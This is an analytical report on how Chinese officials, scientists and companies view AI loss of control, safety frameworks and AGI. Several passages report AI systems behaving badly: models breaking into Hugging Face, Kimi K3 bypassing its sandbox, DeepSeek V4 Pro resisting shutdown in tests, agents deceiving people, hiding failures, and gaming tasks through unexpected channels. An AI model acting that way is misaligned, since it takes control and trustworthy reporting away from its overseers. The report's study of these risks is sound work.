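Readers have disagreed about how much the article means. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious interpretation is that the journal was giving its own opinion and policy hasn't changed. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which might mean only that AI is improving very quickly. The warning about human survival would remain even then. The article doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

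The timing may also matter, because the article came out a few days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and an article about a danger that all countries share would have been useful preparation for such an agreement. This is a guess, since China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

Earlier pieces on Qiushi's website vary widely in emphasis. On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, a commentary there listed biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data as the risks of AI, and didn't mention loss of control. Five days later, the site published its commentary on the Hugging Face break-in. The writer quoted both the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the sceptic Yann LeCun, and concluded that more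 and more people see the risk as real. The break-in alone seems to have changed what the site's editors were willing to publish.

In that commentary, the writer also blamed American policy, arguing that it leaves too much to the market and citing the break-in as proof. The official press can discuss loss of control more easily when the company that lost control is American. The writer concluded that China should govern AI faster while continuing to develop it, and should "absolutely not" refuse the technology.

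By 27 November, the site had become cautious again. Its follow-up recommended that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. The writer noted that AI improves itself quickly and has a very uncertain future, but did not mention the intelligence explosion.

Much of the official language about human control also comes from one sentence in Xi's speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), which calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". TC260 copied these words into the fifth principle of its 2026 edition, and both the July commentary on the break-in and the November follow-up repeat them. The four texts therefore count as one warning. TC260's examples of models evading shutdown are better evidence of concern, because nobody required the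 committee to include them.

### What is binding, what is enforced and what is only said

The main contrary evidence comes from the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Graylin writes, in a report with colleagues, that Chinese authorities still concentrate on whether AI-generated content follows state rules and avoids sensitive politics. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with Beijing, and thinks joint work against criminals and terrorists has a better chance.

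Triolo left the same conference more hopeful. He called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and thought the older focus on public order was beginning to weaken. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo spent much of his time with research institutes that study advanced AI, and Graylin also found that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control. Graylin is pessimistic mainly about regulators and companies.

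Neither gives figures for fines, refused licences or delayed launches, which would be better evidence than conversations. Both also wrote before TC260's third edition and the Qiushi article, but Graylin's claim is about what officials do, and those later texts only add to what they have said.

| Concern | What officials have said | Strongest instrument so far | Evidence of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
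| Forbidden political content | A constant theme | Binding rules since 2023 | Regulators' main focus, according to Graylin's contacts |
| Agents that exceed their permissions | TC260's 2026 edition; the May 2026 guidelines | Guidelines, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Too early to tell |
| AI that escapes human control | Xi's speech; all three TC260 editions; Qiushi | A voluntary framework | None in Graylin's or Triolo's account |

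The statements in the middle row are the most likely to become rules. Agents are already on sale, and they cause ordinary commercial problems, so a regulator can justify controlling them without mentioning extinction. Many of these controls, such as limited permissions and a reliable way to stop the system, would also help with more dangerous AI. The promised AI Law might eventually make such controls legally binding.

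It is less clear who would act on the bottom row. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating advanced models, but he found little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. According to Reuters, TC260's standards allow companies to commission outside safety assessments, but China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

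The goals of controlling information and controlling AI overlap, though. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A government that insists on supervising what a chatbot says about politics also has reason to care whether it can shut the chatbot down. Sheehan and Singer still judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, but they think the technical detail in the 2025 edition may be a sign that Beijing's talk of safety is becoming more than symbolic.

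For now, the official documents differ greatly in legal force. If the hospital agent began adding banned political slogans to its order forms, the regulator could enforce binding rules against the company. If it broke into a supplier's computers, ordinary cybersecurity law would presumably apply. But if it quietly disabled its own stop command while still ordering the right medicines, the clearest official text would be a paragraph in a voluntary framework.

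## What do Chinese scientists and developers say about catastrophic risk?

Chinese scientists wrote about machines that might escape human control years before TC260 did. Several of them now advise the government, run laboratories or sign international appeals. Company executives tend to be less worried. Many treat the danger as distant or as a problem for regulators, though few call it impossible.

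### Angels or devils

In 2015, Huang Tiejun of Peking University published an essay on whether a machine "super brain" could match or surpass the human brain. He later ran the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. According to Logogram, Huang saw no fundamental barrier, because engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in simulation. He thought machines would also have advantages over brains, since they could learn from ever more data, work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves recursively. He expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

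Huang hoped that a super brain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people could escape their physical limits by merging into its evolution. But he admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that people could meet either angels or devils. He gave much better reasons for expecting a super brain than for expecting a kind one, because speed, data and self-improvement would make a machine more capable without making it kinder.

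By 2021, Huang had turned to prevention. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Gao Wen (the scientist who has lectured the Politburo) and five colleagues, traces the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. The seven researchers proposed assessing an AGI's abilities, motives and behaviour separately. This is sensible, because a system can behave well in tests while having motives that would matter only once it had more power.

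They propose countermeasures for two stages. During research, scientists should check the underlying theory, make models interpretable, strictly limit an AGI's basic values and standardise the technology. Once people start using an AGI, developers should prevent human-made security problems, select the system's motives and give it human values.

The paper identifies problems better than it solves them. Logogram found that the seven researchers used "consciousness" to mean both something that helps a machine learn as people do and something that helps it evade control. They also recommended evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to instil human values. But in the next paragraph, they called this extremely difficult and said the only way to do it was to emulate a whole human brain.

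Huang later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but has since said that people shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and should build stronger shields instead. He has also said that investment in managing risk should match investment in development, though he doubted that it would. It hasn't at BAAI, which has produced little safety research, according to Logogram.

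### Four prominent voices and what they signed

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has given some of the bluntest warnings. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He thought the destruction could come from the machines' nature or from malicious people.

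Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. He chaired the advisory body behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xi made the same demand in Shanghai five years later. Xue and Yao co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, wants developers to spend a tenth of their funds on studying risk. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

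These four have supported statements with quite different demands. Zeng signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called on governments to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but didn't specify any measures.

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have made more specific requests. Yao and Zhang are among the conveners, and Singer and colleagues record that Xue signed two of the first three statements. In the first statement, from October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on the red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory later put on its graph. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and developers to show that their most capable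 systems are safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, they also called for red lines that outsiders can verify.

A statement in October 2025 went much further. Its signatories, including Yao and Zhang, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The earlier statements only put conditions on development, which a Chinese official could endorse much more easily than a prohibition. The October appeal prompted Zeng's "Better slow than sorry" interview in China Daily.

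Signing takes little effort, and Logogram finds it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on safety partly to join a global class of farsighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. That explanation fits Yao and Xue poorly, since Yao gave his starkest warning at a conference in China and Xue put human control into a ministry document in 2021.

### From red lines to a procedure

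In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of the most advanced models. It covers four types of risk:

- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example to design a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** a model escapes or undermines human oversight.
- **Accidents:** a model fails in a setting where failure is very costly, such as a power grid.
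- **Systemic risks:** widespread use of AI damages society as a whole, even if no single model has failed.

A red line marks an outcome that the two organisations consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, usually an ability that could help cause such an outcome. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should stop until it has reduced the risk.

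To decide where a model falls, the developer has to consider what it can do, where people will use it, and who or what might cause the harm. A model that can guide a beginner through the hardest laboratory steps in growing a dangerous virus would probably cross the yellow line. It might stay below the red line if only vetted vaccine researchers can use it and the developer checks their queries. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and strip out the safeguards. It might then cross the red line even though its abilities haven't changed. A developer could also bring a model back below a line by restricting access or removing the dangerous ability, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

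The laboratory tested leading models against the framework that same month, and none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Those results are old for a fast-moving technology. The framework's procedure has lasted better, but following it is voluntary, and a developer under commercial pressure may be a poor judge of its own model.

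### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

After Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several Chinese scientists wanted a Chinese counterpart. Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024. The Party's call for an AI safety oversight system a month later encouraged them. Singer and colleagues describe several months of apparent competition, with new institutes opening in Beijing and Shanghai and websites whose operators claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

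The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is a coalition that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so the government didn't have to choose a single institution. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes and said it had government support, though it is unclear from which part of the government.

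CnAISDA can speak for Chinese experts abroad, bring its members together and advise the government. It doesn't test models itself, although several members do. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number belonged to Tsinghua. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name puts it after.

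CnAISDA presented proposals in Paris that go beyond what it has the power to carry out. They include the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The English version also includes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning (预警). The difference matters because a threshold lets developers know in advance when they must act.

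The Chinese text also refers to containing the distribution (分发) of dangerous models. This could be awkward for Chinese companies, which release most of their leading models for anyone to download. In an article about the launch, Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

By July 2026, Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, had concluded that China divides AI safety work among several institutions, and that foreigners were wrong to look for a single safety institute. In his account, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools to test models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute decide which risks matter and why. Zeng's group has developed ForesightSafety Bench, a test that includes catastrophic and existential risks. The network has plenty of expertise, but nothing suggests that CnAISDA can order a company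 to hand over a model or delay its release.

### Too far behind to feel the danger?

On 17 September 2026, a reporter asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, about American calls to slow AI development. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), Xu said that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and so they might see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He suggested that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, and added that China should balance development against risk.

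IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) gave Chinese readers a blunter version in its headline, which said that China's models are weaker and so need to speed up, and left no room for caution later. In the article itself, Xu hedges nearly every step and says that Chinese developers might come to feel as the Americans do if they caught up.

Like Xu, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things, because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Researchers also can't easily study a failure that their own models never produce.

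But the case for speeding up is weak even if the premise is right. Chinese developers can learn about dangerous behaviour without first building a model that shows it. In the week of Xu's remarks, for example, OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Xu also has a commercial interest in speeding up, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models. He said the same day, though, that Huawei couldn't make enough to meet demand, so a modest slowdown might not cost it many sales.

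Chinese models already show some of this behaviour. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) describes agents powered by Chinese models that deceived people, got around restrictions and hid their failures. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed its sandbox the month before Xu spoke.

More evidence came in November with Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the study but did not review or veto the findings, and the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on them. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that the model resisted shutdown in some tests but showed only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators. These results only partly fit Xu's premise. The model may have been too weak to escape, but testers could already observe it resisting shutdown.

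According to the assessment, the August version of V4 Pro is much safer than the April one, but skilled attackers can get around its safeguards. DeepSeek can't stop them from trying because the weights are public.

In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons, and considered deepfake fraud a much more pressing danger. But he didn't think people had AI under control. He said they had expected to lose control only when machines became as intelligent as people, and had instead lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom, so intelligence conflicts with complete control. He has also warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops subjective consciousness. Logogram notes that he is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security, so he too has an incentive, though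 the opposite of Xu's.

### Compliance, testing and "untrustworthy" agents

Most Chinese developers have not taken up either side of this argument. Those Graylin met in Shanghai follow the government's safety rules and already find them burdensome. Graylin and colleagues report that several told him Washington would let them buy more chips if it really cared about safety, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. Testing does use computing power, but a company could just as easily use extra chips to build a larger model. The developers' argument would be more convincing if they promised to reserve some of the chips for safety.

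Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. DeepSeek's decision to pay for an outside assessment is better evidence of concern, because no known rule required it to check whether its model would resist shutdown. But the published assessment of V4 Pro came three months after the version it covers, too late to influence its release. Tencent also had two safety firms test its Hy4 model in November, before releasing it.

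*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a DeepSeek paper from September 2026, describes a system in which agents practise tasks in isolated sandboxes. The system has several units, and a single unit runs about three million sandboxes a day. The sixth of the paper's seven engineering requirements is "Agent execution is untrustworthy". The engineers mean that an agent may corrupt files, use up resources or disrupt other work on the same machines, so the system must contain it. This requirement is about keeping computers running and should not be counted as a statement on catastrophic risk. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, nevertheless presents the paper as a blunt warning that agents can be "untrustworthy", and points out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a co-author. He is the last of more than 130.

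DeepSeek's engineers found agents using unexpected channels to obtain answers instead of solving the task, 范 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek最新智能体论文*. That is a milder form of what OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. DeepSeek is also developing a process in which agents build training environments, new agents train in them, and those stronger agents build more. This is a limited kind of recursive self-improvement, although 范 writes about it as a matter of production. Thorbecke cites Qian's argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in this area, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. A search for Chinese statements about an "intelligence explosion" would miss a paper like DeepSeek's.

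### What the public thinks

Yao's speech disproves Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's September 2026 claim that nobody in China talks about an AI apocalypse. But the Chinese public does seem optimistic. In a 2025 KPMG report, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026). KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries, roughly a thousand in each, around the end of 2024.

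The question was about the overall balance of benefits and risks. Someone who thought AI had a small chance of causing a catastrophe could still answer that the benefits were greater, so the 69% doesn't measure how many people reject Yao's warning. An online survey can also miss older and rural people, and this one took place well before the sandbox escapes of 2026.

Daily experience probably explains part of the result. Most leading Chinese chatbots are free, and people use AI to choose restaurants or avoid hospital queues. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy in Shanghai, told The New York Times that people find AI interesting and useful, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. People also hear less criticism. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and China has no independent trade unions to campaign against automation.

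Some parents said they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government not to allow the models to produce anything harmful. Their trust is better founded for content, where the rules are binding, than for the risk that a model will resist being switched off.

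## What do Chinese labs and institutes mean by AGI, and when do they expect it?

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous because 通用 is also the everyday word for "general-purpose". An official who uses the term might mean human-level AI, or only a chatbot that can translate, summarise and write code. Foreign analysts disagree about which the government wants, and much of the argument concerns one phrase in the State Council's 2017 AI plan.

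### One term, two translations

According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, China announced its intent to build AGI in the 2017 plan. CSET checked this against Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. The papers are good evidence of what scientists were studying, but the scientists could have chosen those subjects without instruction from the State Council.

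The plan gives the claim little support. In the Chinese text, 通用人工智能 appears once, at the end of a list of research topics in a box on basic theory. The topic is "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能, a term that DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as "common AI". The term does not appear in the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The State Council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. If it had decided to build AGI, it would probably have included AGI in those goals.

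Elsewhere the plan is more ambitious, calling for "hybrid" intelligence whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. Hybrid intelligence combines people with machines, and the research topics under that heading include systems with a "human in the loop", so this is not clearly a call for AGI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* sees another hint of AGI in the plan's aim of a "first-mover advantage". CSET takes this to imply an ever-widening lead, because AI will be able to produce better versions of itself, but the State Council does not give that reason in the plan.

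William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET give a stronger argument that 通用人工智能 means AGI. In an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat, they said that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often adding "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This shows what AI researchers usually mean by the term, though an official who included it in a list of mathematical topics may have meant something else.

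In April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, and People's Daily then explained the term. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, a sceptic cites the explanation as proof that the leaders meant systems able to do several tasks. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) interprets it similarly. But the passage Chan quotes also calls the technology "strong AI", which in English is close to a synonym for AGI, and describes it as generalising from experience the way people do. The newspaper's example is a system that combines text, images and speech, as ordinary products now do. The writer may not have distinguished between systems that can do several tasks and AGI in the English sense.

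The strongest evidence for translating 通用人工智能 as "AGI" is the 2026 Five-Year Plan. Just after the phrase about exploring paths to 通用人工智能, the planners promote "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the planners treat the two as separate. It would be odd to search for a path to general-purpose AI if companies already had it and only needed to deploy it, so "AGI" is probably the better translation in 2026. Even so, a month after the plan passed, Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was not to achieve AGI.

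Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that AGI was a distant prospect in 2017 and is now an explicit policy goal, and counts the State Council's targets for AI agents as part of that goal. This argument depends on calling almost any advanced model a step towards AGI. Johnson also quotes the term "AGI" from the 2017 plan, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as using it.

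Johnson has better evidence from local governments. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for AGI in 2020 and called for "new paths" to AGI in 2023. But local officials also use the term loosely. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui both held 通用人工智能 (AGI) competitions for business applications. According to ChinaTalk, the industry ministry listed the term alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots in a funding round, and the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips.

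The 2017 plan therefore did not set a goal of building AGI, even though Chinese scientists who use the term usually mean AGI. Readers can't tell from a translation whether the government is racing anyone to build it.

### The case against bigger language models

The most familiar path to AGI is to scale up language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and expect the model to become more capable. Chinese companies do this too, but many of the country's senior scientists doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects their objections.

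Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares building language models in China to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He says the models lack causal and mathematical reasoning, nobody can interpret them, and adding parameters will never produce AGI. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says the models use too much data and computing power, lose old knowledge when they learn new things, and can't detect their own errors. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, says they do not truly understand the physical world. Huang Tiejun, who wrote about "super brains" in 2015, calls their abilities "static emergence based on big data" because they learn from a fixed collection of text rather than by acting, as living things do.

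Some of these critics have their own projects to promote. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end. Tang Jie of Tsinghua is more persuasive because he has designed several language models and founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai. He thinks that scaling still has a long way to go but doesn't guarantee AGI, and that human-level AI will need some kind of body in the world.

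Results since 2025 have weakened the objection about reasoning. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so it is no longer credible to say that the systems lack mathematical reasoning. But besides adding parameters, their builders trained them by trial and error and gave them tools, such as programs that check proofs. A sceptic can therefore still argue that scaling alone would have failed, though this is a much smaller claim than Zhu's.

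The other objections have lasted better. Leading models still guess at many questions they can't answer, and researchers can explain only part of what happens inside them. Proofs are also weak evidence that a model could look after a toddler or repair a boiler.

Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese research on the weaknesses of language models. They found 78 papers, discarded 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the rest. Several of the 24 are about improving language models, for example by adapting them to specialised subjects or adjusting them more efficiently, so the papers are weaker evidence of a search for alternatives than they first appear. Beijing's 2023 measures also place more emphasis on language models than on alternatives. Of the five items in the section on developing the technology, four are about large language models and one is about new paths, including embodied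 and brain-inspired AI.

### Learning through a body

Embodied AI learns by acting in a physical environment, usually through a robot. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes the path to AGI as a closed loop, and Qian finds parts of the same loop in the work of many Chinese companies and institutes. For a robot that clears tables in a canteen, it might work like this:

1. A model that handles both images and language recognises a glass and understands the instruction to pick it up.
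2. A "world model" predicts what would happen next. If the gripper closes too hard, the glass will break, and if it closes too gently, the glass will slip.
3. The robot chooses a grip and lifts.
4. The result returns to the model as a reward or a penalty, and the model adjusts itself before the next glass.

Unlike a chatbot, which reasons about the glass in words, a world model predicts how the physical situation will change. BAAI, the state-backed laboratory that Huang used to run, describes this shift as a move from predicting the next word to predicting the "next state of the world".

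Zhang Bo of Tsinghua divides the development of AGI into three stages. First, language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual environments, and finally embodied AI interacts with the physical world. Andrew Yao agrees that AI needs a body to understand the physical world, but expects large models to remain the foundation. Many of these scientists want to build on language models, while Zhu wants to replace them.

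The loop is slow for robots because people have to clean up after physical trials, such as dropping a glass, whereas a program can run thousands of software experiments overnight. To collect this kind of physical experience, local governments have funded "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, often with a person steering them.

Qian suggests that the theory also appeals to Chinese companies because they have many factories but too few advanced chips, and it treats robots as more important than computing power. American laboratories have plenty of chips and prefer a theory in which software improves itself.

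But robots may not help China get around the shortage. Graylin and colleagues report that China has an advantage in robot hardware, but that the software that teaches robots to handle objects is the difficult part and the most exposed to chip restrictions. Unitree, a leading robot maker, produced between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 but has done limited work on software and training.

### Wuhan as a test bed

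*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to let AI learn from a whole city. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into Wuhan's factories, laboratories and businesses. The city's AI computing centre hosts the institute's main model, Zidong Taichu, which handles several types of data. By September 2024, the centre reportedly served 300 companies.

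In November 2022, Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute has built a "large-scale social simulator", which combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society of millions of people. Officials could use it to test a decision before making it, such as closing a hospital, and see where the simulated patients went and which roads jammed. Zhu said in October 2024, when the simulator was in version 1.0, that it would also provide early warnings and monitor the movement of the population.

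Hannas and colleagues think the developers want AI not just to aid planning but to help run Wuhan, learn from how people respond, and improve until it becomes AGI. The developers also give it values in advance, which are meant to motivate it to explore and to keep what it learns in line with the Party's priorities. The state-backed institutes see Wuhan as a first step towards using the system nationwide.

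Most of this comes from the developers' own announcements, and there is little evidence for the last step. Hundreds of companies can use a computing centre without their experience being fed back into one learning system. The builders also chose the data and rules that determine how the simulated residents behave, so AI trained on those residents might learn the builders' mistakes. The simulator would be useful to planners and police even if it never led to AGI, which is probably reason enough for a city to support it.

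### Brains and a simulated child

Brain-inspired research starts from the observation that people learn far more than language models do, and from much less data. The artificial neurons in a language model are crude copies of real ones. Zeng Yi, who has warned the United Nations about the risk of human extinction from AI, is building a system from spiking neural networks, in which neurons send brief pulses whose timing carries information, as in the brain. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences want to improve or replace backpropagation, which corrects a network's errors by tracing them back through its layers and takes a lot of computation. They suggest using learning rules that biologists have found in real neurons.

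Zhu's cognitive approach, which he calls "small data, big tasks", copies a child's development instead of a brain's wiring. In a 2026 television interview, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he described Tong Tong, a simulated girl who began in a small virtual room with some toys on a table. His team gave the program a larger room, then a flat with parents, grandparents and a younger brother, then a kindergarten and a town. In one later task, it had to talk to residents to find out who was responsible for a cat.

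Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent. He defines AGI by how an agent gradually develops through a "mathematical space" of tasks, so a program can qualify while it still behaves like a small child. He also says that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the word to raise money. Many of them could reply that their models write working software, which Tong Tong doesn't do.

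### What company leaders say

Chinese executives mention AGI much more often than officials do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot because he wanted to take a moonshot at AGI, and has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Zhang Peng says Zhipu's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is, and its founder, Tang Jie, has talked about research on superintelligence.

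Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), has made the boldest statements. In February 2025, he said that AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what humans can, and that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global output. That September, he said that AGI was certain and would be a starting point, after which AI would develop into superintelligence that surpasses people and improves itself. Alibaba sells the cloud computing that such systems would need.

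At a conference at Tsinghua in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as chief AI scientist, said that once somebody has proved a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

In Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one of several long-term goals. The labs do not expect a conscious or godlike machine. Graylin also reports that DeepSeek thinks AGI requires multimodality, the ability to handle images and sound as well as text.

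Defining AGI by "human work" is practical, but it doesn't specify which work counts. Software might be enough for office work alone, but if the definition includes nursing and plumbing, the labs also need capable robots. This may explain some of the interest in embodied AI.

In Chinese business, "AGI" can mean even less. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a large online guide that Chinese AI enthusiasts maintain under the name "AGI". A third of the guide's 129 recommended foreign sources focus on investment, and its top recommendation is Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business.

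### Self-improvement under other names

In American labs, recursive self-improvement usually means AI writes the code and runs the experiments for the next model. Wu's version also involves the physical world. He argues that existing data contain only what people have already expressed, so AI needs new experience from physical settings. As AI spreads into more of these settings, it could build its own training systems, improve its data and redesign its architecture.

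Qian found that some Chinese laboratories already work on something close to the American version without using the term. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) and reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, MiniMax, which many Chinese competitors consider purely commercial, said that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code.

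These numbers support Qian's argument that differences in terminology hide some of China's progress, but they don't show how fast the laboratories are improving. A hundred new designs might all be slightly worse than the best old one, and the remaining 20% of MiniMax's code may have been the hardest to write.

Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, described a related idea that July. He said AI systems should take a high-level goal, divide it into tasks, act, and use the results to refine their behaviour. Such a system would get better at its job, but that falls short of designing its successor, which could cause an intelligence explosion.

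### When do they expect it?

Chinese AI leaders rarely give a year for AGI. In the United States, OpenAI's Sam Altman has set 2028 as the target for AI that builds its own next generation, and in January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that AI would take over most of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. Chan found no comparably fast timelines among Chinese technology leaders. The best-known long-range exercise, the Tengchong forecast for 2049, comes from scientific academy circles. The table includes undated statements because they are common.

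| Speaker | Date of statement | Definition or event | Year named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun, Peking University | 2015 | People will know whether machines can surpass the human brain | 2025 | Logogram |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | February 2025 | AGI performs over 80% of human capabilities | None | ChinaTalk |
| Gao Wen, Pengcheng Laboratory | February 2025 | AI is passing from "weak" to "strong" | None; already under way | ChinaTalk |
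| Robin Li, Baidu | By early 2025 | Existing AI is "far from AGI" | None | ChinaTalk |
| A senior DeepSeek researcher | 2025 | AI could take over human work | 2035–2045 (in 10–20 years) | Chan |
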